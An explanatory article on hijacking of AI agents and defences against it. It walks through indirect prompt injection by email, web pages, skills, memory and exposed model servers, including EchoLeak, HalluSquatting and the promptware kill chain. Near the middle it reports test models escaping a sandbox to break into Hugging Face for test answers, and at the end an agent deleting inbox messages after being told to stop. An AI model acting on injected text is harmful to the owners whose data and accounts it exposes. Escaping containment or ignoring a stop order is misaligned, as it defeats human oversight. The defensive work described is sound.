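# Defending AI agents against hijacking and unauthorised control

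## What it means to hijack an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and credentials so that it can act as well as answer. For example, an agent can move a meeting in the calendar and write to everyone who was coming, whereas a chatbot would only draft a note about the change. The agent needs its owner's permissions to do this. It also has to read much text its owner did not write, such as incoming mail, web pages and the output of other programs. Hijacking means making someone else's agent pursue the attacker's aims with the owner's permissions. The attacker may not need the owner's password or a flaw in the owner's computer, because controlling something the agent reads can be enough.

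People have adopted these systems quickly. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users run on their own machines and connect to their files, mail and calendars, came out in November 2025. By May 2026, more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). The paper also counts over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in the project.

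### The parts of an agent

An office assistant agent, for example, might read its owner's mailbox and the web, keep notes from one day to the next, and send messages in the owner's name.

The assistant is built around a language model, which can only take in and produce text. Ordinary software called the harness supplies the model's prompts, runs its tools and stores its memory. The tools are programs with defined inputs that search the mailbox, fetch a web page, write a note or send a message. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness recognises the format and runs the program. Zeng, Severi and colleagues point out in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that prose in any other form does nothing, because no parser accepts it as an action.

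*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of memory: the current conversation, storage that lasts one session, storage that persists across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. The assistant's notes persist across sessions, so a sentence that gets into them on Monday can affect what the assistant does on Friday.

A hijacked agent can also expose credentials, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists as keys and access tokens for outside services, session tokens, and one-time passwords that arrive by email. Anyone who can direct an assistant's searches of a mailbox can therefore collect the login codes that other services send there. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a better scheme, argues that agents today mostly hold broad secrets that work for whoever presents them, protected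 by controls that carefully worded text can persuade the agent to abandon.

Pirch and colleagues describe how the parts work together. An event, such as a message from the owner or a timer, starts the loop. The harness assembles a system prompt from the agent's standing instructions, relevant memories, tool descriptions and session history. It adds the owner's request and sends the whole list to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result, and sends the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness reaches its step limit. The owner then gets a reply.

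### One hostile email

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message looks like a routine note from a supplier, but it also contains a passage below the visible text, in type too faint for a person to notice. The passage is worded as if the owner were also asking the assistant to find the correspondence about a certain contract and send it to an outside address.

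The harness runs the mail tool and appends the message, including the hidden passage, to the list. On the next turn, the model outputs a search for the contract. The harness runs the search and adds the correspondence to the list. The model then writes a request to send a message, with the contract in the body and the attacker's address in the recipient field. The request is well formed, so the harness carries it out with the owner's credentials. Finally, the model produces a good summary of the morning's mail. Whether the owner sees the two extra steps depends on how much of the transcript the software displays.

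No component malfunctioned. The mail server received a valid login and a valid message, and the harness executed a valid call. This makes the attack awkward for a defender used to looking for broken or foreign software.

An attacker can hijack an AI agent through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Researchers had mostly assumed until then that the attacker was the user, typing malicious prompts directly into the model. The paper showed that a stranger could attack remotely by planting text where a model would retrieve it, and it listed personal assistants that read and send email among the likely targets. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses "agent hijacking"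 to mean a type of indirect prompt injection in which an email, a file or a website carries the instructions. The word "hijacking" fits other routes equally well, such as a tampered tool or a forged order in the owner's name.

### One stream of tokens

A language model can act on a sentence in a supplier's email because it receives the email, the owner's request, the standing instructions and the notes as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then repeatedly predicts the next token. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a collapse of the boundary between instructions and data, because once the harness has flattened its sources into one context, the model has no built-in, verifiable record of which parts carry authority. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents, including two whose main selling point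 is security, and found that all four feed trusted and untrusted text into a shared context.

Modern models use role tags to label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. Developers train models to give these roles different weight, so that a model treats a tool's output as information and never as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models' internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the role from that activity. Because only the tags varied, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the probes on text whose style and tag disagreed. In one model, text that was written like a user's request but tagged as tool output registered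 as 88% user and 9% tool, so its style had overridden the tag.

The measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most.

The same paper also contains evidence on the other side. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested, from the GPT-5 generation and its contemporaries, obeyed it 0 to 2% of the time, so training against injection clearly has some effect. Their explanation is that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to track where text came from, so the defence fails when an attack takes an unfamiliar form. The direct evidence for this comes from models with open weights, because the probes need access to a model's internals. If the explanation is right,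 an email can hijack an agent by sounding like the agent's owner, despite the email's label.

### Why the database remedy does not transfer

Security engineers have met a similar problem before, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A careless site builds each query by pasting the visitor's text into a command. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command. Parameterised queries fix this completely. The site sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap, so the database can only treat the text as a value, whatever it contains.

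In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned readers not to expect prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection can be. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This resembles SQL injection, but a database engine handles commands and values by different mechanisms, so a programmer can force a visitor's text to be treated as a value. A model processes everything by predicting the next token and has no separate slot for the CV. Filtering for suspicious phrases, marking the data and training the model to favour instructions all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks prompt injection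 may never have a complete fix, and proposes that engineers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its privileges by someone who lacks them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy had worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records, and the company lost them.

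Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and its user's, and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare first added a command that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that also carries the right to use that file. The user passes the compiler a capability for the debugging output, and cannot pass one for the billing records unless the user already holds it.

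The office assistant is a deputy in this sense. Xu and colleagues describe agents as using privileges on the user's behalf, so a small misreading can result in a sent message or a completed payment. Hardy's compiler could be repaired because it wrote its statistics at one place in its code and its debugging output at another, which let a programmer attach the right authority to each. The assistant lacks this separation. A single process turns its whole input stream into the next action, and a request to send a message doesn't show whose words led to it. An assistant that has just read fifty emails may have handled material from as many as fifty parties.

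The NCSC argument concerns the model, and David C says only that there is a good chance no complete fix will come. The argument does not show that a system containing a model must stay open to attack. He recommends ordinary, non-AI safeguards that constrain what the system can do, including designs that impose a separation from outside the model. He also advises reducing the likelihood and damage of an attack, and not using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable. This advice seems right on the evidence so far. An owner should assume that some hostile email will eventually succeed in steering the assistant, and should set its permissions accordingly.

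### Neighbouring problems

Jailbreaking can look similar to hijacking because it also works through wording. In a jailbreak, however, the attacker is the user, who is trying to get a model past its provider's rules, and no third party loses control of anything. Ye and colleagues distinguish the two by channel, with chat jailbreaks arriving in the user's messages and hijacks in tool outputs.

Criminals who run their own agents are not hijacking them. Zeng and colleagues cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to automate parts of their work. The agent was serving the people who had started it, so although the provider can close their accounts, no owner needs to regain control of it.

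An agent can also overstep with no attacker involved. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards off, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers (OpenAI, 2026). Limiting what an agent can reach also helps in such a case, but checking who gave the order does not, because nobody ordered the break-in.

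### What network defences take for granted

Defenders of AI agents borrow much of their vocabulary from network security, where people have dealt with hijacked machines for decades. They also borrow tools, each of which depends on assumptions about network traffic and machines.

A firewall controls traffic between networks or machines that operate under different security policies. The simplest kind, the packet filter, checks addresses and connection details but not content. More advanced ones check whether traffic follows the rules of its protocol, or whether an email carries a forbidden type of attachment. *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (2009), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, advises blocking everything that the policy does not expressly permit. A firewall can only block traffic that passes through it, and NIST noted that attacks between internal machines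 often do not. Unwanted traffic must also differ from wanted traffic in some feature the firewall can examine. The supplier's email comes from a permitted mail server in a correct format, and the problem is the meaning of one paragraph.

Intrusion detection means monitoring events in a computer system or network for signs of a security violation. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) describes systems that watch network traffic, look for unusual flows, or follow the logs, running programs and file changes on a single machine. LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* describes two main methods. Signature detection looks for known bad patterns, and anomaly detection looks for departures from a model of good traffic. The defender therefore needs either attacks that recur in recognisable form or normal activity regular enough for a departure to stand out. But an attacker can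 phrase an injected request in endless ways, and the assistant's normal activity changes with every task its owner sets.

A botnet is a collection of captured machines that take orders from one attacker. Its command-and-control channel carries the orders out and the results back. *BotSniffer*, by Gu, Zhang and Lee, identifies this channel as what distinguishes botnets from earlier malicious software, and notes that it is hard to detect because it often runs over ordinary protocols, including the one that carries web pages. Defenders still prefer to target it. *CoCoSpot*, a method for recognising such channels from their traffic patterns, starts from the view that the channel is a botnet's weakest link and that disrupting it leaves the captured machines ineffective. This approach assumes that foreign software stays on a machine and has to keep contacting the attacker. The hijacked assistant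 has no foreign software on it. It received its only order in an email and carried it out within the same task, although Greshake and colleagues foresaw in 2023 that an injected model could also return to an attacker's server for new instructions.

Some of these assumptions clearly still hold for agents. The assistant's messages still leave through a mail server, where ordinary software can block them. At each step of the defence, from listing the ways an attacker could get in to recovering from an attack, defenders have to work out which of the other assumptions also hold.

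## Listing the ways an agent can be taken over

A defender's first job is to list everything that can put text in front of the model or use the agent's permissions directly. The office assistant reads mail and web pages, loads descriptions of its tools, rereads its own notes, holds keys to other services and sends its context to a model server at every step. An attacker could use any of these. For each one, the defender should record what carries the attack, what the attacker must already control, what the attacker gains and how long the gain lasts. The duration affects the clean-up. If a hostile email misleads the assistant once, the owner has one bad task to fix, but a hostile line in the notes can affect every task until someone deletes it.

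The list should also separate laboratory demonstrations from attacks on real victims. Researchers usually demonstrate hijacking on accounts and machines they control. These demonstrations prove that a method works, but defenders can't learn from them how many criminals use it.

### Text that the agent reads

Hostile instructions can reach an agent through emails, web pages, shared documents, calendar invitations, and messages from strangers or other agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adds images and audio, for models that accept them. An attacker needs only the owner's email address to send instructions to the mailbox. A web page takes more effort, because the agent must have a reason to visit it, but one page can affect every user whose agent retrieves it.

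During the task, the attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow. Control usually ends with the task, but the message stays in the mailbox, so a later search can retrieve it. Brodt and colleagues also describe injected instructions that stay inactive until the user makes an ordinary remark, such as thanking the assistant. This delay gets around designs that restrict the agent only while it handles untrusted material.

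The best-known example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it and published it in June 2025. The attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the victim's own files and followed the instructions, writing confidential data into the address of an image. The victim's browser then requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. The image matters for an inventory because it let Copilot send data out just by displaying its answer, without a tool for sending messages.

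Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack on Google's equivalent product may not need any user input either. For example, an assistant that sorts new mail on a timer will read a hostile message while its owner is asleep.

### Hostile text on the public web

Researchers discovered EchoLeak, but the public web is the easiest place to see what attackers do in practice, since anyone can download a large sample of it. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for familiar injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the raw matches came from articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and requests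 that AI systems leave a site alone. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, which it judged crude. The number of injections it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a small base.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the injections used a few recurring templates, and about 70% sat in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as comments and metadata. The team also ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models to test whether the injections worked. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models complied less when the page kept its structure.

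The security companies report more serious aims. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a dozen live cases and a scam advertisement whose author hid instructions in the page to get an automated reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had fooled an ad-checking agent in real use. It found one page with 24 separate injection attempts. Destroying data was the second most common aim it recorded, at 14.2%, after making the model produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%.

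Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closer to showing harm. One site it found posed as documentation for programming software and hid text claiming that a $3 licence key would clear an error. Zscaler gave a test agent browsing and payment tools with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. The attacker's real cryptocurrency wallet had also received money, but SC Media reported that none of the payments matched the small sum the site requested, so they may not have come from agents. A second site impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two of the 26 models judged it genuine in at least one test, but none did when they could compare it with the real site. One web domain appears in both Zscaler's and Unit 42's lists of hostile sites, so their evidence partly overlaps.

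None of these surveys includes a confirmed victim, but they probably undercount skilled attacks. Google's first filter looked for stock phrases, and Ye and colleagues found that recent models mostly ignore plain fake commands. Google's method is therefore best at finding the attacks least likely to work. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and no public archive covers private mailboxes, where an attacker who wants a particular company's contracts would go.

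### Tools, skills and packages

An agent also reads text written by the makers of its tools, because the harness adds each tool's description to the prompt. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that lets an agent do a new kind of job. A package is a bundle of code that other software downloads and runs.

To use this route, an attacker has to publish something that the owner or the agent will install, or take over something they have already installed. The attacker can gain much more this way than from an email, because a hostile description can influence every task, and a hostile script no longer depends on the model once it is running. Deleting the skill removes its text from the prompt, but not anything the script has already installed.

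Attackers already use this route. ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw, hosts more than 56,000 skills. The security company Koi gave the number of malicious skills as 341 in the title of its report on the marketplace. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites the same report for a figure of 824, presumably because Koi continued counting. Neither figure shows how many people installed the skills.

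### Names that agents invent

Publishing a hostile skill is easy, but an attacker still has to get people to install it. In July 2026, Spira and colleagues described a way around this problem, which they call adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting. It exploits language models' tendency to invent plausible names.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "clone librepods", which means downloading a copy of the project's repository (its folder of code). A GitHub address includes both the owner's name and the project's, but the programmer has given only the project's, so the model fills in the owner. If it guesses an owner who doesn't exist, an attacker can register that name, put a hostile project there and, without contacting any victim, wait for another agent to make the same guess.

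To measure how often models guess wrong, the researchers first asked six models for the address of each of 15 projects, 100 times per project. The models named the wrong owner 0.9% of the time for five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects created in 2025, probably because the newer projects were too recent to be in the training data. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, nobody had registered the owner name the model invented. Models from all three companies in the test often used the project's name as the owner's name, so an attacker could predict many of the guesses without querying a model.

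Skills had the same weakness. When asked to install "skill vetter", the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw usually dropped the word "skill" and requested a skill called "vetter", which didn't exist. It did this in 38 of 40 trials across four models. Across 14 skills on one model, 127 of 140 trials produced a name that an attacker could have registered.

Spira and colleagues then tested the whole attack. They registered the invented names, published harmless copies of the real projects and skills under those names, and counted how often agents fetched them. Separately, on their own machines, they added hostile instructions to the copies and counted how often the agents obeyed. The overall success rate, found by multiplying the two rates, ranged from 20% to 65% on six coding assistants, and from 40% to 100% on OpenClaw and two similar assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. The 40%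 came from OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 Codex, the only model that fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused to run them. In some tests the agent opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives someone else a command line on the machine. That would be enough to recruit the machine into a botnet, although the researchers didn't build one.

The samples are small, with 20 runs for each coding set-up and 10 for each assistant set-up. At 95% confidence, 4 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, and 10 in 10 with a rate as low as 69%. All the coding runs used a single project, librepods. The researchers call their results a lower bound on the real exposure, which seems too strong. Because they published only harmless copies, the malware scanners at GitHub and ClawHub had nothing malicious to detect. They cite other work showing that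 simple tricks can evade such scanners, so the scanners may offer little protection, but the study didn't test this.

The most useful result for a defender is that, in tests with the coding assistant Cursor, the agent found the right address in 93.4% of the runs in which it searched the web first, and in 0.9% of those in which it didn't. The agents decided for themselves when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Still, one model was right every time it searched and wrong every time it didn't. Spira and colleagues therefore propose that the harness force a search before fetching anything. This won't always help. For one project that shared its name with others, about half the runs went wrong even with the phrasing that worked best elsewhere.

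They also suggest that platforms register the likely wrong names in advance and redirect them to the real project, scan uploads for injected instructions, or stop two owners from using the same project name. The last idea would be awkward on GitHub, where people who copy a project to work on it normally keep its name.

The companies mostly regarded the problem as someone else's responsibility. GitHub replied that registering an available name is expected behaviour. OpenClaw's policy is to trust whatever the operator installs, and Cursor and Anthropic ruled the report out of scope for their reward programmes. ClawHub acknowledged the risk and was considering reserving the riskiest names. An owner who lets an agent install things should therefore not rely on anyone else to check the names.

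### Memory and configuration files

Memory poisoning means planting hostile text in an agent's notes, its standing instructions or a database it searches, so that the agent reads it in later tasks. An attacker usually has to hijack the agent once beforehand to make it write the text, but anyone who can edit the files directly can skip that step. The effect lasts until someone finds and removes the text, which may take a while because an entry such as "the owner prefers contract copies to go to this address" looks like an ordinary preference.

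The mailbox can also serve as a memory. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay by Brodt and his co-authors on Schneier on Security, gives the example of hostile text that sits in an email archive and takes effect again each time the assistant summarises old mail. Clearing the notes wouldn't help in that case.

Configuration files are an easy target in programming work, because many coding assistants look for a file of rules in the project they are working on. Spira and colleagues put hostile rules in a project, and assistants asked only to download a copy of it loaded the rules and sent summaries of the user's conversation to the researchers' server. The office assistant would run a similar risk if it looked for standing instructions in a shared folder where colleagues or clients could save files.

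### Stolen keys and exposed model servers

Someone who steals the assistant's credentials doesn't need to deceive the model. A copied mailbox token lets the thief read and send mail directly, and a copied key for a commercial model lets the thief run up charges on the owner's account. Access lasts until the credential expires or the owner cancels it. Filtering what the model reads doesn't prevent this, so the inventory should list each credential separately, with where the harness stores it and what it gives access to.

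Attackers can also get in through the server that runs the model. People who don't want to pay a provider can run models themselves, often with a program called Ollama. If they leave the server open to the internet without a password, anyone can send it requests. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. According to Techzine, attackers find such servers through search engines for internet-connected machines and start trying to exploit them within hours of their being listed. Security researchers call this practice LLMjacking.

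Attackers used to exploit exposed AI models for free answers, but in 2026 they began running agents on them. In March, Zenity Labs recorded someone connecting an exposed server to a kit of more than 150 hacking tools, and in June, Sysdig saw exposed models directing an automated attack tool. The most detailed case comes from the security company Symantec. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy server posing as an unprotected AI service, and that over the summer the operators of an attack agent sent it their entire working prompt. The prompt defined about 74 tools and instructed the model to scan for targets, break into websites, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

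The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests, mostly from visitors looking for open models, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files. Poireault (2026) points out in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the honeypot didn't run the attacker's tools. Symantec's evidence therefore shows what the operators wanted a model to do, but not how many break-ins they achieved.

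In these cases the attacker takes over a model and supplies the agent. The owner pays for the computing while the attacker stays anonymous. An exposed model doesn't by itself put the owner's mailbox at risk, but it can if the same machine also offers tools. Markovic lists servers that connect models to tools among the attack agent's targets.

An agent can also be taken over when it connects to a model server that an attacker controls. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which someone found a researcher's honeypot and added it to a service offering "free" models. A real coding agent then connected and sent it the session history, the contents of files and a list of its tools. The honeypot did nothing with this data, but a hostile operator could have read it all and written the replies. Because the harness runs whatever tool call the server returns, the operator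 would have controlled the agent without any injection.

Finally, someone who can change a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, may be able to make it misbehave in response to a cue they choose, for as long as anyone uses that copy.

### What happens after entry

An attacker can combine several of these routes. Brodt and colleagues argue that injected text has developed into promptware, which works in several stages, as malware does. They arrange the stages in a kill chain, the security term for the series of steps that an attacker has to complete. For the office assistant, the seven stages would look like this:

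1. Initial access: the hostile instructions enter the model's context, perhaps in the supplier's email.
2. Privilege escalation: the text persuades the model to do something that its training or standing instructions forbid. This is jailbreaking, although here the words come from a third party and not from the user.
3. Reconnaissance: the model looks through its own context to find out which tools, accounts and data it can reach.
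4. Persistence: the instructions get into the notes or another store that the assistant will read again.
5. Command and control: the assistant fetches new orders from the internet, so the attacker can change the goal after getting in.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other programs, devices or people, for instance when the assistant copies the hostile text into messages to its owner's contacts.
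7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the contract, the payment or whatever else the attack was for.

With promptware, reconnaissance comes after entry, and the victim's own model does it. Attackers using ordinary malware normally study a company's network before breaking in, looking for machines with known weaknesses. A promptware attacker can send the same email to thousands of people without knowing what any of their assistants can do, because each assistant works that out itself. Defenders therefore get no early warning from suspicious scanning outside the network. The first sign may be an assistant listing its tools or searching for passwords when its task calls for neither.

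On an ordinary computer, privilege escalation means moving from a limited account to a more powerful one. A model has no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues use the term for getting the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. They accept that an attacker can skip this stage if the model would carry out the injected request anyway. This will often be true of an office assistant, because forwarding documents is part of its job.

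There is less evidence for the full chain than the diagram suggests. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents. They count at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. The essay on Schneier's site describes two demonstrations in detail. In one, researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video from the victim's camera. In the other, an email made assistants leak data and copy the hostile text into new messages. Neither demonstration included reconnaissance or command and control. The essay also counts both as persistent because the invitation and the email stayed in the victim's account, but by that standard almost any hostile email would be persistent.

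Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as a tool for structured thinking and say that attackers may skip or merge stages. Used this way, it helps defenders who expect some injections to succeed, because it gives them several later points at which to stop the attack.

### An inventory for the office assistant

The owner can build the list by following the harness through one task and writing down every source of text it adds to the context, along with who can write to each source. The keys and servers the harness uses also go on the list. The table below shows what the list might look like for the office assistant, assuming the owner runs the model on a private server and lets the assistant install skills. An owner who does neither can cross out some entries.

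Several of the routes depend on the same few permissions. An attacker who comes in through an email, a web page, a skill or the notes still needs the mail search to find the contract and a way to send it out.

| Route | What the attacker must already control | What the attacker gains | How long it lasts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, invitations and shared documents | An email address, or a document the assistant will open | Use of the mail search, notes and sending tools | One task, and again whenever the assistant retrieves the item | EchoLeak and other demonstrations by researchers |
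| Web pages | A page that the assistant will visit | The same tools | One visit, repeated while the page stays online | Hostile pages online; some models paid in a sandbox |
| Tool descriptions, skills and packages | A published tool or skill, perhaps under a name the assistant will invent | Influence over many tasks, and often code running on the machine | Until removal, or longer if a script has installed something | Malicious skills on ClawHub; HalluSquatting in tests |
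| Notes and standing instructions | One earlier success, or permission to edit the files | Influence over later tasks | Until someone deletes the entry | Demonstrations by researchers |
| Mailbox tokens and model keys | A copy of the credential | Direct use of the mailbox or the paid model | Until it expires or the owner cancels it | Attackers tried stolen keys on Symantec's honeypot |
| The owner's model server, if open to the internet | Nothing beyond an internet connection | Free computing, and any tools the server offers | Until the owner closes it | Attackers running agents on exposed models |
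| A model server run by someone else | The server to which the harness sends its context | Everything in the context, and the choice of the next tool call | As long as the harness uses that server | A real coding session reached a honeypot |
| Model weights | The model file or its training | Misbehaviour on a chosen cue | As long as the owner uses that copy | Laboratory research |

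## Limiting what a hijacked agent could do

If a hostile email eventually hijacks the office assistant, the damage depends on what the assistant can do at that moment. David C advises designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, because a successful injection gives the attacker roughly that access. If the answer is unacceptable, the owner has to remove some of the agent's access.

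Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights its job needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. It is fairly easy to apply to a program with one job, but an assistant's job changes with every request. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) points out that owners therefore usually give an agent more access than any single task requires.

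Alhindi also measured the effect of a strict limit, using seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls access through capabilities, the combined references and rights that Hardy preferred. The agent worked through banking and chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% of the time when the kernel allowed only the functions each task needed. When there was no attack, the agent completed 58% of tasks with the limit and 68% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

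This was close to a best case, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's solution, whereas an owner has to guess them in advance. All the runs also used one older model, GPT-4o mini. But the limit did not depend on the model's judgement. When a script replaced the model and tried everything the attacker wanted, the kernel still stopped 73% of the attacks.

Every successful attack used only functions the task needed. In about half of them, the agent had access to the payment function so it could pay a bill, but it paid the attacker instead. It could do this because permission to use the function didn't restrict who could be paid.

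In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure what a defence would allow, including actions that the agent never tries. At each step of a task, they present the defence with tool calls that the task doesn't need and record which ones it would allow. They weight each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action involving money or other people. The score is the allowed calls' share of the total weight. With only two such calls, a reversible read and an irreversible payment, a defence that allowed only the read would score 1/28, or about 4%, while one that allowed only the payment would score about 96%. A separate score counts the necessary calls that the defence allows, because a defence could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

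Two of the five defences tested had almost the same leakage score, but the slightly stricter one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. A stricter defence is therefore not always less useful. For the office assistant, permission to send only to people in the address book is much better than permission to send to anyone.

### Three rules for dangerous combinations

An assistant without any risky permissions would be of little use, so several security specialists have tried to identify the combinations that matter most.

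In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into finding private data and sending it out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Displaying an image can be enough to communicate externally, as in the EchoLeak attack. Willison notes that software companies have mostly fixed such flaws by blocking external communication, but that they can't do this for users who combine tools from different makers. He also distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying.

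The trifecta is about stolen data. It doesn't cover an email that makes the assistant delete the mailbox, which requires no outgoing channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third element. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session:

- process untrustworthy input
- access sensitive systems or private data
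- change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent should have human approval or some other reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context, so hostile text from the previous session does not carry over unless the agent saved it somewhere. Meta also lets an agent change its combination partway through. For example, it can search the web and then open private files, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it opens them.

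An agent can satisfy this rule and still do harm. For example, a hijacked agent without access to private data could send spam. Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst consequences of injection and as a supplement to least privilege.

David C quotes a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the owner can't search the owner's mailbox or send mail in the owner's name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while the stranger's email is in its context. The restriction has to last that long because injected instructions can be written to take effect only after a later remark from the user.

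This rule has the advantage of treating a colleague's email differently from a stranger's. But the harness has to identify who wrote each passage, and a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox would get the supplier's privileges.

### The rules applied to the office assistant

The table below divides the assistant's work into tasks. The harness runs each task in a new session with its own permissions. The first four satisfy the Rule of Two, as long as the owner can trust the text of the contract.

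| Task | What the assistant may do | What the harness withholds | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the morning's mail | Read new messages and display plain text | Sending, web access, images and changes to the notes | A hostile email distorts the summary |
| Research a supplier online | Fetch web pages | The mailbox, the notes and all logins | Hostile pages bias the findings, and the requests reveal the owner's interest |
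| Send a contract to a colleague | Read one file that the owner names, and send it to someone in the address book | New mail and web access | The file contains hostile text, or goes to the wrong colleague |
| Put an invitation in the calendar | Read one invitation and create one entry | Mailbox search and sending | A false meeting, or a hostile title that the assistant reads later |
| Answer a supplier's questions from past correspondence | Read the question, search the mailbox and draft a reply | Sending without the owner's approval | The owner approves a reply that gives something away |

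The last task needs all three of Meta's properties, because the supplier's question is untrusted, the correspondence is private, and the answer goes outside the company. Under the Rule of Two, the assistant therefore can't do it alone. The owner has to check each answer, which uses up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save, and a supplier who writes in the evening has to wait until the owner is back at work. The assistant could send a fixed acknowledgement overnight, but not the information the supplier asked for.

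The stricter rule that David C quotes would also change the first task. The assistant would have to read each stranger's message without seeing the rest of the mailbox, so it might not notice that two messages are about the same dispute.

### Sandboxes, accounts and credentials

These limits work only if something other than the model enforces them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to process, so it could not block the deletions.

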